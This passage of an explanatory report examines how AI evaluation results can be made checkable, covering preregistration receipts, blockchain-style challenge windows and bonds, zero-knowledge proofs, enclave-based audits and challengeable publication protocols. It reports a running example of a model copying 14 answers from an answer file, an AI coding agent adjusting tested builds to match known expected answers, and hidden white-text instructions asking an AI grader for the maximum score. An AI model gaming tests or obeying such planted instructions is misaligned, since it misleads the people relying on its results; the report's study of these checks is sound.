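Numbering runs consecutively through an outside registrar also helps reveal unpublished ones. If the evaluator publishes run 7, readers will ask about the other six. The identifiers that falsify generates don't show such gaps, because they combine the time with random digits. Öztürk has named outside numbering as one possible fix. His ideas for the next version of PRML also include a field, "leaves_total", which would presumably record how many claims belong to a set, so that readers could notice missing ones.

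If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer already knows how many times the test was run. A buyer could ask for that number, but a developer who wants its model to pass has little reason to volunteer that the published run was, say, the fifth.

The third remedy is to link the run log to the commitment. Software writes the manifest's hash into the log when the run starts, and a reader later checks that the logged hash matches the manifest. In August, Öztürk called the lack of this link the main technical gap in PRML, and falsify now has commands for it. The link makes it harder to attach a convenient plan to an old run, but an evaluator who controls the machine can still edit the log unless the machine signs it.

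Vaccaro relies more on disclosure. Researchers using her template state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests and attest that data collection hasn't begun. They must also report results for every variant they listed. She accepts that researchers can lie but thinks a written record makes lying riskier, which is probably true for those with a reputation to lose.

One of falsify's own examples is a test of SynthID-Text, a method for watermarking AI-written text, with six pass marks timestamped on 11 October 2026. The published results met the criteria in 8 of 12 outcomes and missed them in 4. It is reassuring that the project published the failures, but a reader still can't tell from the receipt alone whether there were other plans.

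### What NIST and PREP-Eval ask evaluators to fix

PRML locks in whatever the evaluator writes down, so the evaluator needs advice on what to write. The obvious source is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The guide is still a draft. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's list of AI evaluation news showed no final version in early December. On 24 November, NIST announced another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". Comments on that draft are open until February 2027.

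AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to Öztürk, it compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, though Öztürk has an interest in reading it that way.

The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. It also recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they develop or run anything, and that they check any automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. But it does not cover how to interpret results, and a pass mark is largely a matter of interpretation.

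PREP-Eval is more demanding. Before collecting data, evaluators should record the project's purpose, the criteria for success, the methods and why they chose them, and how they will analyse the results. They then submit the plan, publicly or privately, to a repository that timestamps it. They can change the plan later, but they have to list and explain the changes in the final report.

The criteria for success should cover uncertainty as well as the metric. If the evaluator in the 500-task test had required the score to exceed 0.8 by two standard errors, the provisional result would not have been a pass.

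Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. Five reconstruct studies that other researchers had already carried out, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the forms fit many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show whether evaluators would stick to a plan when the results disappointed them.

### Whether an ordinary assessment plan is enough

An assurance firm told Öztürk that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing begins. If the client and the firm both have dated copies, neither can easily change the pass mark without the other noticing, so a hash adds little. Öztürk called this the best objection he had heard and conceded that his extra layer may be needed in fewer cases than he thought.

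He replies that PRML provides evidence from outside the project's own history. This matters when the client and the firm both want a pass. They could agree to replace the plan, and a regulator who later asked for it would see only the new one. With an outside timestamp on the original, the regulator could detect the switch, as long as it had received the hash beforehand.

The regulator doesn't need PRML for this. For a single test with one attentive regulator, it would be enough for the evaluator to email the plan before the run. The evaluator could also deposit the plan with an established service such as OSF Registries, which Vaccaro recommends and which hosts more than 100,000 public registrations. Hashing is most useful when the plan has to stay secret, or when there are too many plans for people to check by hand.

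Öztürk has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for evidence that anyone wants PRML. By then, someone who relies on evaluations must have made a PRML receipt a condition for accepting an evaluation, a customer must have paid for work that uses PRML, or a host framework must have built it in as an option. If none of these happens, he will only maintain the project. The first would be real evidence that people who rely on results want PRML. A paid engagement would be much weaker evidence, because one curious customer would be enough.

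The test originally had a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a host framework. Öztürk postponed the deadline and added other ways to pass, then published a correction in August explaining that his internal records already contained the changes. He disclosed them well before either deadline, as people should when they revise a plan. But the changes made the test easier to pass, and readers can tell only because he left the original terms visible.

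## When a challenge period catches a wrong result

A timestamp can fix the pass mark, but someone still has to examine the run to find out whether the score is right. Checking every result thoroughly would cost about as much as running every test twice. Optimistic acceptance is cheaper. A result becomes final at the end of a challenge window unless someone objects, so only disputed results need a hearing. However, a lack of objections may mean either that the result is right or that nobody checked it.

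### Refereed computation

Suppose a client with a weak computer pays several servers to do the same long calculation. If all the servers agree and at least one is honest, the answer is right. If they disagree, the client has to find out which ones are wrong without redoing the calculation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum gave a method for this in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and built a prototype for Windows programs. They named the general model "refereed delegation of computation" in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011).

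Each server records the state of its computation after every step and commits to the records with hashes. Two servers that disagree started from the same input and ended with different outputs, so there must be a first step where they differ. The referee asks both servers for their state at the midpoint. If the two states match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. The referee then carries out the one disputed step and sees which server got it wrong.

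One honest server is enough to catch a wrong result, however many others are dishonest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that with more than two parties, the referee can repeat the search for the disputed step and eliminate whoever got it wrong, until all remaining parties agree.

In the 500-task example, two people might run the same scoring program on the same transcripts and get 404 and 390. Nine rounds of narrowing would find the first task they scored differently. With only 500 scores, they could compare the two lists directly, but narrowing becomes worthwhile for disputes about the model's own computation, where a single answer can take billions of operations.

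*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extended the idea to judging which of two models is more accurate when each true answer takes an expensive experiment to find. In the simplest version, two rival experts report the models' outputs and the true answers for a sample of cases. If the experts disagree, the referee checks one disputed value and accepts all the values from whichever expert was right about it. The referee needs at most one experiment, provided that one expert is honest and follows the procedure exactly. This is a strong assumption in AI evaluation, where an honest expert who made one slip could lose the whole dispute.

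### Dispute periods on blockchains

Every computer on a blockchain network such as Ethereum repeats the same calculations, so the network can handle only small ones. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed a system called Truebit to get around this limit. One party does a large calculation off the network and posts the answer with a deposit. Anyone can challenge the answer, and the network then checks only the single step on which the two parties disagree.

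Optimistic rollups use the same method for whole ledgers. They process transactions away from Ethereum and post claims about the resulting balances. A claim becomes final if nobody disputes it in time. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, posts a claim about once an hour and allows about seven days for disputes. Whoever posts a claim must lock up a bond of 3,600 ether, worth about $9 million at the October 2024 prices in Arbitrum's documentation.

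Optimistic oracles, such as UMA, accept a claim about the outside world, like who won an election, if nobody disputes it during the challenge period. These claims can't be checked by rerunning a computation, so holders of UMA's token vote on the disputed ones.

In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) applied the challenge period to AI model outputs. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would make challenges unnecessary, but they judged it impractical for large models.

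### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a false result brings the cheat a gain G if it survives the window and costs a bond B if someone catches it. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating brings in (1 − p)G − pB on average, compared with reporting honestly. This is negative, so cheating fails to pay, when

p > G/(G + B).

With a gain of 100,000 and a bond of 25,000, the chance of catching the error, p, must exceed 80%. If each checker independently has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that all n checkers miss it is 0.9^n. The chance that at least one catches it is 79.4% with 15 checkers and 81.5% with 16, so exceeding 80% takes at least 16 checkers.

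The checkers probably won't be fully independent, though. Sixteen people who search the transcripts with the same software will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case they are no more likely to catch an error than one person. The chance of detection would then be 10%, and the bond would have to exceed 900,000.

The formula also assumes that the party posting the bond is the one that gains from cheating, but in AI evaluation the evaluator might post the bond while the developer gets most of the gain. A developer who expects to earn a million from a pass could quietly reimburse the evaluator for a lost bond of 25,000 many times over. The bond should therefore reflect what the developer stands to gain, and the developer should probably post part of it. Reputation also helps deter established evaluators, which could lose years of work as well as the bond if caught cheating, but a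 new firm has much less to lose.

Large bonds can be expensive for honest evaluators if referees make mistakes. An evaluator who wrongly loses a bond of 25,000 in 5% of tests pays 1,250 per test on average, and may stop testing.

A low detection rate can be enough to deter cheating when the gain from cheating is small. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge system for customers who pay someone else to run a model and worry that the provider will secretly substitute a cheaper one. It gives a 5% chance of detection as a possible target. At that rate, a penalty of about 20 times the saving is enough, and the saving on one request may be less than a cent. For a false evaluation result worth 100,000, the same 5% would require a bond of 1.9 million.

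### Why checkers stop checking

Checkers who earn money only by finding errors have little reason to keep looking when results are nearly always right. Once they stop, cheaters can again expect to go uncaught. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, worked out what happens if everyone cares only about money. In their simplest model, one checker pays a cost to check each claim, always finds the error if there is one, and wins the bond. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so the checker randomizes whether to check and the other side randomizes whether to cheat. The checker checks just often enough for cheating to break even, which is G/(G + B) of the time, or 80% in the example. Rewards from bonds therefore raise detection only to the deterrence threshold.

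If a check costs 1,000 and the checker loses nothing when a false result slips through, the evaluator cheats 4% of the time, and one result in 125 is both false and unnoticed. Quadrupling the bond to 100,000 reduces cheating to 1%, but it also reduces checking to 50% because there are fewer false results to find. The share of results that are false and unnoticed therefore falls only to one in 200.

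In this model, adding checkers doesn't raise the chance that at least one of them checks. It stays at 80% because each checker relies more on the others. With 16 checkers, each would check slightly less than 10% of the time. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend having as few checkers as possible, with a few spares in case others go offline.

They expect real systems to do better, since some people check out of altruism or to protect their reputation. That seems likely for AI evaluation, where an academic can publish a refutation of a famous result. These motives are less likely to help with a little-known entry in a long register.

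Paying people a fee for each check doesn't ensure that they check, because they can take the money without looking. Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed planting errors instead. Their system, Truebit, would require the party doing the calculation to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and would pay a jackpot to whoever reported it. The jackpot has to cover the checks that find nothing, so it must be at least a thousand times the cost of one check. They estimated that users would pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of each task.

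An AI register could plant errors more often. In the example, with a reward of 25,000 and checks costing 1,000, planting errors in more than 4% of results would make it worthwhile to check every result. The register could commit to a list of the planted errors beforehand, so that it couldn't pass off a real mistake as a planted one. Users would have to wait for the window to close before relying on any result. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because checkers paid for finding altered totals will look for those and not for reward hacking.

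Another approach is the attention test. In Conway and colleagues' version, a checker has to hash the answer together with their own address. If the hash is below a threshold, they must respond within a set time or pay a penalty. They can't tell whether they have to respond without knowing the answer, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of the computation. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops randomised tests of this kind for rollups. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead replaces planted errors and jackpots by having checkers submit evidence that they did the computation independently.

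These tests fit AI evaluations poorly. In the 500-task example, a checker could run the scoring program, get 404 and pass the attention test without reading any transcripts. That checker would miss the 14 copied answers.

A register that pays people to watch for wrong results also has to account for operators who collect rewards under several names. In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) studied operators who register under many names and do the computation once for all of them. Using Arbitrum's costs at the default settings, they found that a reward that does not shrink as more names join could support at most two independent operators. Making each extra name more expensive, or reducing the reward beyond a target number of names, could raise this to about 30.

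Yao and colleagues supplement voluntary challenges with random audits funded by user fees. This seems the most practical option for AI evaluation, because the auditor gets paid even when the result is right. But an auditor who examines a tenth of results can contribute at most ten percentage points towards the 80% in the example, so the auditor would have to check the highest-stakes results much more often.

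### How long the window should be

Arbitrum's seven-day challenge period is based mainly on how long an attacker could block messages, not on how long it takes to find an error. The Ethereum community generally believes that an attacker could do this for at most about a week before people intervened. Arbitrum's FAQ gives the period as about 6.4 days. A dispute that starts at the last moment can add another seven days.

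An evaluation register would have to give people time to read transcripts and perhaps rerun tasks. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone finds an error, the chance of catching it passes 80% on day 16 and 95% on day 29. Each extra day adds less than the one before, while a developer waiting to release a model may lose about as much on day 29 as on day 2. Most readers will probably look at a result in the first few days, so the later days would add even less. The challenge period should start when challengers get the transcripts, because they can do little with only the score.

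One reason AI evaluators can use a shorter challenge period than rollups is that they can supersede a wrong result years later, whereas a rollup generally can't recover money it has released. The exception is when someone uses the result to justify an irreversible decision. A developer can't recall published model weights, so a result that supports publishing them should have a longer challenge period.

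### Frivolous challenges

If challenges are free, a rival can use them to delay a result. Challengers may also guess instead of checking. Landis (2023) found in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that a checker with little or nothing at stake does better to object at random and risk the penalty than to pay for a proper check.

Arbitrum sets the size of its bonds partly by the cost of delay. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion of users' assets, and delaying all withdrawals by a week would have cost about $3.27 million in lost returns, according to an estimate in its documentation. Setting deposits this way would cause problems for AI evaluations. A $2,000 deposit wouldn't deter a rival who gains $50,000 from a week's delay, but a $50,000 deposit would exclude nearly every academic, including those who are right. Arbitrum lets challengers pool their money, which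 helps if they can persuade others to contribute in time.

Reducing what a rival gains from delay would probably be better. The register could keep the result visible, marked as disputed, and hear all the objections together. In Conway and colleagues' system, bad-faith challengers can start one dispute after another, so the worst-case delay grows with the number of challengers. Arbitrum's current protocol handles competing claims together and limits the extra delay to seven days. A register could also reject, without a hearing, any challenge that doesn't name a specific task or rule.

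### Collusion

A cheat can also challenge itself. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, describes a proposer who posts a false claim and secretly controls one of the challengers. If an honest challenger objects, the proposer gets its own challenger to win the dispute first and collect the reward. The cheat then loses only the share of the bond that does not go to the winner. With a gain of 100,000 and a bond of 25,000, the deterrence condition becomes much harder to meet:

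| Share of bond paid to the winning challenger | Cheat's real loss | Required chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25,000 | Above 80% |
| 50% | 12,500 | Above 88.9% |
| 90% | 2,500 | Above 97.6% |
| 100% | 0 | Even certain detection isn't enough |

According to Lee, most rollups pay nearly all of the bond to the winner, though Arbitrum guarantees only 1%. Truebit destroys part of the bond for this reason. But the smaller the winner's share, the less reason honest people have to check results. Lee suggests holding rewards in escrow and having challengers commit to their challenges before revealing them. An AI register could also require challengers to identify themselves, which most blockchain systems can't do.

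The cheat might instead pay a challenger to keep quiet. In the example, a successful challenge costs the cheat 125,000, including the lost gain, while the challenger wins at most 25,000, so any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes paying a large reward to a party that betrays such a deal and tells the truth. Here the reward would have to come from somewhere other than the bond. Having several independent challengers also makes bribery more expensive, because the cheat has to pay all of them.

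A friendly challenger could also raise a deliberately weak objection and lose, so that the result appears to have survived scrutiny. Arbitrum attaches disputes to claims rather than people, so if one honest challenger drops out, another can continue. A register should similarly let someone else raise a rejected objection again with better evidence.

### Challengers who cannot run the model

Anyone with enough computing power can check a rollup, because the software and the transactions are public. But many of the most important AI models run only on their developers' servers. If only two outsiders have access, each would need a 55% chance of catching an error, independently of the other, for there to be an 80% chance that at least one of them catches it.

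Developers can also cut off access more easily than an attacker can block messages on Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who bribes the people assembling each block to leave out a challenger's messages. In the paper's simplest model, if the challenger needs to get 10 messages into 100 blocks, the attacker needs at least 9.1 times the challenger's budget. A longer window makes this attack more expensive, but an AI developer can close a challenger's account for free and keep it closed for the whole window.

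In Truebit, a party who fails to respond in time loses the dispute. An AI register could likewise rule against a developer who refuses to supply evidence that the registered plan said would be available. If the evidence is confidential, a referee with access could examine it or rerun the disputed tasks on the challenger's behalf.

Challengers can find many errors, including the 14 copied answers, from the transcripts alone. They need access to the model mainly to check whether it produced the transcripts.

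### When a rerun gives a different score

Refereed computation relies on honest parties getting identical results. AI models often give different results even when they have no random settings, because graphics chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the dispute procedure for model training always fails unless the parties control these differences. Conway and colleagues make the results match by using simpler arithmetic, which slightly reduces accuracy.

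Differences between evaluation scores are much larger. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 500 tasks and gets 80%, and a challenger then tests it on another 500 tasks from the same pool. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, so the 95% margin for the difference is about five points either way.

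If the challenger gets 77%, this doesn't refute the original result, because two honest evaluators would differ by at least three points about a quarter of the time. To bring the margin down to three points, each evaluator would need to run almost 1,400 tasks.

The challenger can do much better by rerunning the same tasks and comparing the two results for each task. Suppose the first run solved 400 tasks and the second solved 385, again three points fewer. If 20 tasks changed from success to failure and 5 changed the other way, the margin of error is only about two points, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large less than 1% of the time. But if 65 tasks changed from success to failure and 50 changed the other way, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The totals are the same either way, so the challenger has to publish the results for each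 task.

Even a clear difference doesn't show who made the mistake, since the model version or the harness may have changed between the two runs.

Stored outputs avoid most of this. If both sides score the same 500 transcripts with the same deterministic program, they should get the same total, and any difference comes from an altered file, different software or a scoring mistake. The referee can narrow the dispute to one task, as in refereed computation. Evaluators should therefore store and hash every output before publishing the score, although somebody may still have to rerun a sample to check that the named model produced them.

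For such reruns, the parties must agree in advance how much difference to accept. Yao and colleagues measured how much honest runs vary on four types of graphics chip for each operation inside a model. If two parties' results differ by more than this, they narrow the dispute to one operation, which a small committee can rerun and vote on. In tests on three models, no attack that stayed within the measured tolerances changed the model's answer, and no honest run triggered a dispute. Tolerances based on worst-case theory were looser, and even the better version let up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeed. Yao and colleagues designed the system for models with public weights, though a developer could give selected checkers what they need to check a closed model.

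A tolerance on the total score is much cruder. MLPerf, a benchmark of AI computing speed, has its own tolerance and review schedule, but a pass rate on 500 tasks is noisier than a speed measurement. Suppose a register rejects a result only if a rerun on fresh tasks scores more than five points lower. An evaluator whose model really scores 78% could report 80%, and the rerun would catch this only about 5% of the time. Five points is a reasonable allowance for chance, but it also lets a dishonest evaluator turn a narrow fail into a pass.

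### Disputes over what the test means

In the 500-task example, both sides could agree on exactly what the transcripts contain and still disagree about the result. The challenger thinks that a model that copied from an answer file didn't solve the task. The developer might reply that finding the file was resourceful and that nobody had forbidden it. A referee can't settle this disagreement by rerunning a step.

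In 2026, contributors to a forum discussion of *ERC-8274*, a proposed Ethereum standard for verifying AI outputs, suggested labelling each judgement by how it is settled. An objective outcome, such as whether a trade made money, settles some judgements, while others depend on a weighted vote, perhaps with bonds and a challenge window. Although this is a forum proposal, evaluation registers would do well to copy the distinction. Optimistic oracles show that a vote can always produce an answer, but whether that answer is right depends on who votes and what they stand to gain.

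Requiring deposits can do harm in this second kind of dispute. A challenger with a good argument about an ambiguous rule might lose a deposit because most of the panel disagreed, and others with good arguments would then stay silent. It would be fairer to require deposits only where the registered plan gives a definite answer, and to send other disputes to a panel that is named before the run and publishes its reasons.

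With a registered rule on copied answers, the panel would avoid that argument, because the referee would only have to check 14 transcripts for copying. But no rule can settle whether a model that solves 80% of the tasks is safe to release, because people who accept every score can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

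## Prototype tests of signed and checkable evaluation results

Before anyone can argue about the 14 copied answers, they need to know that the transcripts came from the named model and the registered test. The evaluator's signed attestation shows only that the evaluator vouches for this. Several research groups have tried to prove more with prototypes that use cryptography or special hardware. Most of the evidence comes from the designers' own tests on small cases.

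### What goes into an attestation

The attestation for the 500-task test should name the evaluator, the exact model version and the test version, ideally with the hash of the registered plan. It should also give the result, the time, and a link to the evidence with a hash of the linked files.

Readers also need to know whether the evaluator has since revoked the attestation. If the evaluator withdraws the score of 404, anyone who kept the old file can still show it to a buyer, and the signature will still pass verification. The evaluator therefore has to publish the revocation where buyers know to look.

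The signature on an evaluation result shows only who made the statement. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such records to a logbook kept by an aircraft's own crew. The crew may be honest, but every entry comes from the people under investigation. If somebody swapped the model before the run, the evaluator's software could still sign a well-formed record that names the wrong model.

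### Two kinds of record on Ethereum

The Ethereum Attestation Service (EAS) lets people define a schema and publish signed records, called attestations, that follow it. Schema number 3655 is for evaluating AI agents and has 19 fields (EAS, 2025). Six record the addresses of the evaluated agent and the evaluator, the time, a final score, a confidence level and a grade. Twelve break the score down into correctness, capabilities and domain, and the last points to a file with the details. Evaluators can revoke their attestations.

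The schema has no field for the version of the model or the test. An agent can keep its address when its owner replaces the underlying model, so a good score for the old model would appear to cover the new one. The evaluator could put both versions in the details file, but the schema doesn't require this. About a month after its creation, the schema had only four attestations, all on a test network.

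Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a standard for AI agents that deal with strangers, includes a validation registry. According to CryptoSlate, an agent's owner sends a request that names a validator and the agent, links to the work and gives a hash of the request's contents. The validator answers with a score, a link to evidence, a hash and a tag. It can give a provisional answer first and a final one later, which would suit a challenge window.

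The validator might rerun the job, check a cryptographic proof, rely on special hardware or be a trusted judge. Ethereum defines the format of the request and the answer, but not the validation method. A score of 80 could come from a mathematical proof or from someone's opinion, and readers would have to follow the link to find out which. The owner also picks the validator, much as developers pick their evaluators.

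One project has connected several of these parts. Its post in the discussion forum for the *ERC-8004* standard describes an adapter that opens a challenge window, narrows a dispute over four billion steps to a single step in 11 rounds, and records the outcome as an EAS attestation.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data used. The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to support the benchmark scores of private models.

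The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then runs the model on the test items as usual and saves each input and output. For each item, it computes a proof that weights with a particular hash produce that output from that input. A reader checks the proofs, confirms that the hash is the same in every proof, and compares the outputs with the right answers.

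The developer can publish every output or add a further proof that reveals only the overall score. If it publishes every output, readers can look for problems it didn't report. For example, a face recognition system may perform well on average but much worse on some groups of people. Revealing only the score keeps rivals from training on the outputs, but it also prevents this kind of check.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on simple classifiers, image models and small language models. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set and the key for checking them took up less than 100 megabytes. Making the proofs is the largest difficulty. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates, so if each of the 500 tasks took 10,000 tokens, the developer would need five million proofs. The developer can compute them in parallel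 and release the answers before the proofs.

After release, a user who suspects that the provider has switched to a cheaper model can use the same hash to demand a proof that a particular answer came from the tested weights. Demanding proofs for a random sample of answers would give some assurance about the rest, with much less computation than proving them all.

Later researchers have mostly worked on larger language models and other claims about them. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports generating proofs in under a second, but these proofs tie a response to the model's training dataset and don't verify the model's score. *VRMaaS* (2026) cites zkGPT, a 2025 system for language model outputs, and VeriLoRA, a 2026 system for fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) came closer to what an evaluator needs. Its proofs show that a model with committed weights gets a claimed value on a stated set of texts, without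 revealing the weights.

In April, Bicakci (2026) judged in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that such proofs still required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Even if proofs took less computation, outside evaluators would still face two problems. First, whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the tasks, so a developer that keeps its weights private will see the tasks. It could then train its next model on them, or even the current one if it saw them before committing to the weights. The proof would be just as valid if the model had memorised the answers. Second, the proof covers only the model's arithmetic, not the files and tools around it. All 14 copied answers could come with valid proofs, because the model did produce them.

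### Running the test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can set aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer certifies. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved version of the software.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to run AI safety benchmarks for parties that don't trust each other. The developer and the evaluator each check that the enclave is genuine, then send it their encrypted files, so the developer never sees the tasks and the evaluator never sees the weights. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A second enclave can later prove to users that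 they are talking to the tested model.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering exam questions, summaries and toxic language. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed its weights to four bits each.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Exam accuracy |
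|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. Running a test in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics chip. A run of five million tokens would take 31 days and cost $290 in the enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the graphics chip. The running time is a bigger obstacle than the money, which most evaluators can easily afford. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, though they haven't tested this.

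Compression is more worrying because it can change the result itself. The enclave can certify that the small model derives from the large one, but their exam scores differed by 7.5 points. The model in the 500-task example passed by only 0.8 points, so an attested pass for the compressed version would be weak evidence that the full model would also pass.

The enclave's secrecy also makes results harder to challenge. The test code outputs only an overall score, so a challenger would have no transcripts to search for the 14 copied answers. Evaluators could fix this by having the enclave publish a hash of the transcripts and keep an encrypted copy for a referee to open in a dispute.

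Bicakci proposes a similar design for public agencies that use a language model to help judge grant applications. It would also suit evaluators who use one model to grade another's answers. Each signed record would link the original document, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt and the output. The clean-up removes hidden instructions, such as a request for the maximum score in white text, and lists what it found. This happens outside the enclave, so an auditor would have to repeat it from the original file to be sure that nobody had removed anything else. The paper doesn't test a prototype. Bicakci also notes that the record would show which rubric the model used, but not whether its assessment was sound.

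Sokolov ran a small test of tying a signed record to the state of the machine, using a security chip simulated in software. The checking program accepted a good record, flagged a changed model fingerprint, rejected a reused hardware report, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. All four results were correct, but the record was invented and the model's fingerprint was a stand-in. The test shows that the components work together, and Sokolov doesn't claim it shows anything about security on real hardware.

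With sealed hardware, readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the evaluator's machine. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would let readers choose which manufacturer to trust, but a flaw in any of the chips could then leak the weights or the tasks.

### A record that others can challenge

Errors can also enter a result between the test and publication. Suppose a manager at the evaluator approves the statement that the model provisionally passed, and an editor later deletes "provisionally". The run, the evidence and the manager's signature are all genuine, but the manager never approved the published statement.

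*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol designed to prevent this. Before publication, software checks six things about the exact version going out: the evidence, the runs behind it, the disclosure of what was or wasn't measured, the human approval, the page readers will see, and the plan for recording later changes. Each check gives a pass, a fail or "cannot verify", and a pass on one can't make up for a problem on another. If all six pass, the software can issue a permit for one publication. Later challenges, corrections and withdrawals go into the record without overwriting earlier entries.

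On 12 September 2026, Tiltack and colleagues tested whether different programs applied these rules in the same way. Two programs produced records and two verified them, which gave four pairings. The researchers wrote 80 types of case, froze the programs and the expected answers, and then used a public source of random numbers to generate three instances of each type. They report three different counts for the 240 instances:

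| Count | Question it answers | Instances included |
|---|---|---|
| 183 of 183 | Did all four pairings give the expected answer? | Only those from the 61 types that the researchers scored |
| 210 of 240 | Did the raw outputs match expectations on every applicable check? | All, before any exclusions |
| 219 of 240 | Did the four pairings agree with one another? | All, whether or not the answer was the expected one |

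The 57 unscored instances come from 17 types that the researchers withdrew and two where the specification was ambiguous. All 21 instances on which the pairings disagreed belong to withdrawn types. Another nine instances, on which the pairings agreed but didn't fully match the raw expectations, seem to account for the gap between 219 and 210. These nine probably come from one withdrawn type, one ambiguous type, and one type that the researchers scored after leaving out part of the comparison.

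For the ambiguous type, all four pairings accepted a record whose measurement evidence had a different hash from the one committed earlier. The specification didn't make clear whether the two hashes had to match, so the pairings' agreement doesn't show that accepting the record was correct.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. In trial runs, the researchers had found nine discrepancies in 192 instances. They then withdrew three types of case, which left 183 instances and no discrepancies, so they knew before the official run that this set could give a perfect score. An AI coding agent had also adjusted all three tested builds, partly to match known expected answers. In 36 of the 183 instances, the software connecting the programs supplied one verifier's final classification.

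Dropping those nine instances resembles what the developer wanted to do with the 20 broken tasks, but it can be justified. One of the nine was supposed to contain two events in the wrong order, but they had not been swapped, and the programs had rejected the record because of an unrelated timing error. Readers can judge the decision because Tiltack and colleagues published both sets of figures. They describe the test as an in-house consistency check and say that an independent implementation is still needed.

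Tiltack and colleagues also built an alternative around in-toto, a system for signing records of the steps in making software. At first, it handled four of seven cases about required runs correctly. In one of the others, it accepted a different run in place of the required one, which could let an evaluator submit its best run. With added rules, it handled all seven correctly. Signing every step therefore isn't enough without a rule about which steps must be present. Because they built this version themselves and chose the cases after inspecting both systems, the comparison doesn't show that their own protocol is better.

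### Certifying a discovery

An AI research agent may run dozens of experiments and report a good result that a similar agent could have reached without them. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol to determine whether the experiments mattered.

The researchers register the task, the model, the budget and the statistical rules before the run. The result must first beat a baseline on a sealed test. Then fresh agents try to reach the same score with the same starting information, but without the original agent's experiments. If any of them succeeds by a valid method, the claim fails. If none of 96 succeeds, a new attempt's chance of success is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or about 4.7%, with 99% confidence. A result that clears both stages passes "Core". An optional third stage, "Evidence", compares agents that get real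 feedback with agents that get uninformative messages.

| Case | Fresh agents that matched the score | Core | Evidence | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tuning | 0 of 96 | Pass | Pass, after a code correction | $61 |
| Simulated catalyst | 0 of 96 | Pass | Pass | $54 |
| Device calibration | 0 of 80 | Pass | Not run | $19 |
| Knapsack puzzle | One, with two solutions | Refuted | Not run | Not given |
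| Yacht data | 0 of 96 | Pass | Inconclusive | $39 |
| Radar data | 0 of 96 | Pass | Inconclusive | $33 |
| Bean data | 0 of 96 | Inconclusive, then pass | Not evaluated, then pass | $48 |

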